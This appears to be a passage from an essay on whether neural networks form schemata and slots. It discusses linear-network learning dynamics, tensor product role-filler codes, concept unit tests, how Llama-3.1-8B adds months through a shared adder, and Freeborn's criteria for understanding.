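In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied a network with trained hidden layers. Its input is an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and its output is a set of completions, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". Early in training, the hidden patterns for all items are nearly alike. Plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish, and finally one species from another. The network forms these categories from the properties that items share, without being given them.

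Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained the order mathematically in 2019 for networks without nonlinearities such as ReLU. Their method splits the table of items and properties into independent contrasts, each with a strength. For example, a table might list a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, which all grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

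| Contrast | Strength |
|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 1 |

If the weights start small, the time to learn a contrast is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. Learning to separate animals from plants therefore takes about 58 per cent as long as learning to separate the canary from the salmon. Between those two times, the network's output for "canary" is 1 for moving, 0 for having bark, and 0.5 each for flying and swimming. These are the average properties of the animals in its training data, much like the default values of an animal schema.

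Hidden layers can acquire categories with defaults through ordinary training. But the theory of linear networks can't predict whether any one unit will stand for animals, because without a nonlinearity the axes for single units are no different from any other directions. The theory also doesn't explain slots, since a hidden pattern for "canary" doesn't need separate places for the bird that eats and the insect it eats.

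### Slots as role-filler codes

Slots raise the binding problem, since a network has to represent which item is in which slot. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations as a solution. Each filler (the item in a slot) and each role (the slot itself) has its own list of numbers. The tensor product of a filler and a role contains every number in one list multiplied by every number in the other. The full representation is the sum of the tensor products of all the filler-role pairs.

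*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates the idea with the sequence 2, 1, 7. We can represent 2, 1 and 7 by the fillers (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first, second and third positions by the roles (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each product of a filler and its role then has two rows of three values.

| Pair | Upper row | Lower row |
|---|---|---|
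| 2 in first position | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 in second position | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 7 in third position | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Whole sequence | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

Six units hold the whole sequence. To find what is in first position, we multiply the three values in each row by 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and add the products. The upper row gives 1 and the lower row gives 0, and (1, 0) is the filler for 2. Other weights recover the other positions. The sequence 2, 7, 1 has a different code, with 1, 2, 1 in the upper row. If we added the fillers without roles, both sequences would give (2, 2).

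Each slot in this code has its own subspace, even though every unit helps represent at least two positions. The subspaces aren't at right angles, so separating them takes a more general linear map than a rotation. With the roles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each slot would have two units to itself. Slots can therefore resemble modules at any of the levels that Saha and colleagues distinguish.

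To test for such codes in trained networks, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the following procedure:

1. They describe each input as pairs of roles and fillers, such as "dogs" as subject and "chase" as verb.
2. They train a second model to reproduce the original network's activation patterns from these pairs. It can use only a tensor product representation followed by a linear transformation.
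3. They put the imitation patterns into the original network and check whether it still gives the right output.

Zhang and McCoy applied this method to recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. When given the imitation patterns, the networks produced the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time. The imitations were less exact for language models reading simple subject-verb-object sentences, where they explained over 60 per cent of the variation in activity at the final full stop.

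A good imitation alone doesn't show that a network has reusable slots. The sentences used 77 occupations, each as either subject or object, and five verbs, which makes 159 possible pairs of a word and a role. A code with an unrelated pattern for each pair could imitate the network at least as well, but it wouldn't be a role-filler code, because its patterns for "chef" as subject and "chef" as object would have nothing in common.

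McCoy and colleagues have better evidence of reuse. They trained the imitation model without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, though the word appeared in other roles. The model still imitated the network's patterns for those sentences, which it couldn't have done if the network's patterns for "scientist" in different roles were unrelated. They also edited the network's activity to move "clever" from the subject's adjective slot to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. They report role-filler structure in seven language models, including GPT-OSS, which they examined on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

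In both studies, the researchers chose the roles and used inputs with an obvious structure. The results support the claim that language models have slots for grammatical positions, but they don't show that the slots have default values, or that "subject" and "verb" belong to a larger schema for helping or chasing.

### Reuse and tests for concepts

A network that has schemata should use the same part in many situations. In 2024 Laura Driscoll and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on many tasks reused dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of change in activity that perform a particular computation. For example, several tasks required the network to remember an angle, and it used the same ring of stable states for all of them. When units could have only positive activations, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and removing a cluster harmed performance on the tasks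 that depended on it. The networks could also learn new tasks quickly by recombining motifs.

A ring that can hold any angle works like a slot, and its reuse across tasks is schema-like. But a motif for remembering an angle is a procedure and contains no knowledge of what usually happens in a given situation. The connection to clusters also depended on the type of unit, as it did in Saha and colleagues' comparison of softplus and tanh networks.

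Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts. They tested five image networks on 18 kinds of drawing with invented names. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. Each kind combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two types of edge, so we can think of layout, shape and edge as three slots.

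| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Does the network name a drawing by its layout, shape and edge? | About 98% correct |
| Type | Does a detector for "vertical", trained on some kinds of drawing, work on others? | About 75% correct after training on one kind per concept, higher with more kinds |
| Modularity | Can we remove the layout information and still detect shape and edge? | Largely yes |
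| Causality | After that removal, does the network stop telling layouts apart when it names drawings? | No, in all five networks |

The modularity result shows that the layout information was separable, but in the causality result, removing it didn't have the expected effect on the names. The part that named the drawings may have used another copy of the layout information, or a separate code for each whole combination, such as "horizontal ovals".

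However, the removal method may explain this result. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each slot, and only at the network's final layer. Removing more directions damaged every slot. They point out that a better method might change the result. The networks may still have had causally effective concepts, but the study shows that finding separate, readable slots isn't enough to establish how a network produces its answer.

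### Why months on a circle don't lead to clock arithmetic

A language model could answer "What month is six months after August?" using a schema for the calendar or a general procedure for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours. When the interval was no longer than one full cycle, the model was right 82 per cent of the time for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours.

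Llama represents the months on a circle, much as small addition networks represent numbers, but it may not get from August to February by going round this circle. At the end of the question, where the model combines August with six, information about the answer had appeared by layer 18, yet Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

To find the month eight months after June, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition using waves that repeat at fixed intervals, or periods. The main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. A wave with period 12 would be at the same point for 2 and 14, but a wave with period 10 is at different points for them, because 14 shares its point with 4.

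The researchers used training to find subspaces in which they could copy a month, an interval or an answer from one question to another with the expected effect. Before the hidden units of layer 18, they could change the month or the interval separately with over 95 per cent success. After those units, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. Layer 18 therefore appears to add the two inputs together.

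| Intervention | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months | The model answers "February" | About as accurate as the model's normal answers about months, and at least 40% accurate for all three cycles |
| Copy the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem | The model answers 14 | The expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month |
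| Set the waves for "four months after March" to a sum of 6 instead of 7 | The answer changes from July to June | Answers shift as expected, but the waves must be ten times their normal size |
| Set 28 hidden units in layer 18 to zero | Addition fails | Accuracy falls from 95% to 24% |
| Set all the other hidden units in layer 18 to zero | Addition survives | Accuracy falls from 95% to 86% |

When the researchers copied activity into addition problems, sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, though both correspond to March, so the model hadn't yet converted them to months. The extra 100 in some answers also fits the account, because all six periods divide 100 exactly, which makes the waves the same for 14 and 114.

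The 28 units are about 0.2 per cent of the layer's hidden units. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their output weights pointed mostly into the subspace for sums. Using the same criterion, they found 16 units for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. As in small addition networks, the units form clusters with different periods, and the units in each cluster together give a position on that cluster's own circle. The model therefore has a local group of units for addition, and those units encode sums in a distributed way.

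This is strong evidence of a shared adder, like the one Exoo and colleagues found in a small transformer. The adder has one slot for a starting point and one for an interval, and these can hold different kinds of content. But it contains no calendar knowledge. The model supplies August's number before the addition and converts 14 to February afterwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse the conversion. To call the 28 units an addition module in the strict sense, we would also need to know that removing them leaves unrelated abilities intact.

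The study covers one model and only questions about moving forwards in time. The circular representation of months may matter for other questions, such as how many months separate July from September. But for the questions studied, interventions were needed to show that the model used ordinary addition, because the circle alone would have suggested clock arithmetic.

### When a network understands addition

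One reason for looking for schemata is to decide whether a network understands a subject or has only collected correct answers. The philosopher David Freeborn offers criteria for this that don't mention units or modules. According to Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of that thing.
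2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable rules connect the model's terms to the thing itself.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

In modular addition, the property is the modular sum of each pair of numbers. The connecting rules specify, among other things, which symbol stands for which number and that the highest-scoring output counts as the answer. To test for memorisation, Freeborn proposes changing features that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b turns 5 + 4 into 6 + 3. A network that has only memorised the answers to some pairs might not answer both correctly.

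Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60 per cent of the pairs modulo 113. The network grokked, and a few frequencies then dominated its scores. He concludes that it had moved from memorising to understanding, because one procedure now covered the whole table. His notion of understanding is deliberately thin. It comes in degrees and requires neither consciousness nor the ability to explain the rule.

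Freeborn proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, that deep learning systems usually understand a subject in disconnected fragments, each of which works only for part of the subject. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, he gives three reasons why fragments should be the default. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, many of which are patchworks. Training in small steps finds local solutions before general ones. Once a patchwork answers the training examples correctly, the training objective provides little pressure to reorganise it. A network will usually find a unified solution only if something favours simplicity, such as weight decay, and the subject has a simple rule to discover.

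Modular addition meets both conditions, so it shows that unification is possible but not how often it happens. Freeborn accepts that the task is highly artificial but defends it as a model organism, a case chosen because it makes the process easy to see. As evidence of fragmentation in larger systems, he cites image classifiers that rely on texture or background instead of shape, and a study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues that found language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics".

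Even for modular addition, the sequence from patchwork to unity is less regular than this account suggests. Some of Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised immediately, with no long period of memorisation. Freeborn states that a network without weight decay keeps memorising indefinitely, but networks have also generalised without it, with dropout or in unstable training runs. Dropout may count as another pressure towards simplicity. The unstable runs are harder to explain this way, unless instability is also such a pressure. If any cause of unification can be called a pressure towards simplicity after the fact, the hypothesis becomes difficult to refute.

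Freeborn also describes memorisation as a separate internal response for each training pair. But a network can memorise unrelated answers in shared units, so fragmented knowledge doesn't imply local encoding or separate modules.

Simplicity is also hard to measure. Freeborn says that a system with understanding compresses its data, meaning that a description of its rule and remaining errors is shorter than a list of the data. Listing all 12,769 answers modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits. The 65,536 weights leading into the hidden layer of Nanda and colleagues' transformer would take more, even at two bits each. The network counts as a compressed version of the answers only if we describe its algorithm instead of its weights, and choosing that description requires the kind of analysis that researchers have completed for very few networks.

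Llama provides evidence on both sides. It uses one adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, the kind of reuse Freeborn associates with unified understanding. Yet Feucht and colleagues found that it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Most of its mistakes within one cycle involved going past the end, as in "two months after December". On the month questions it got wrong, its internal activity still led to the right sum in 63 per cent of their tests. By Freeborn's criteria, Llama often has an adequate model of the sum but can't reliably use it to work out the month.
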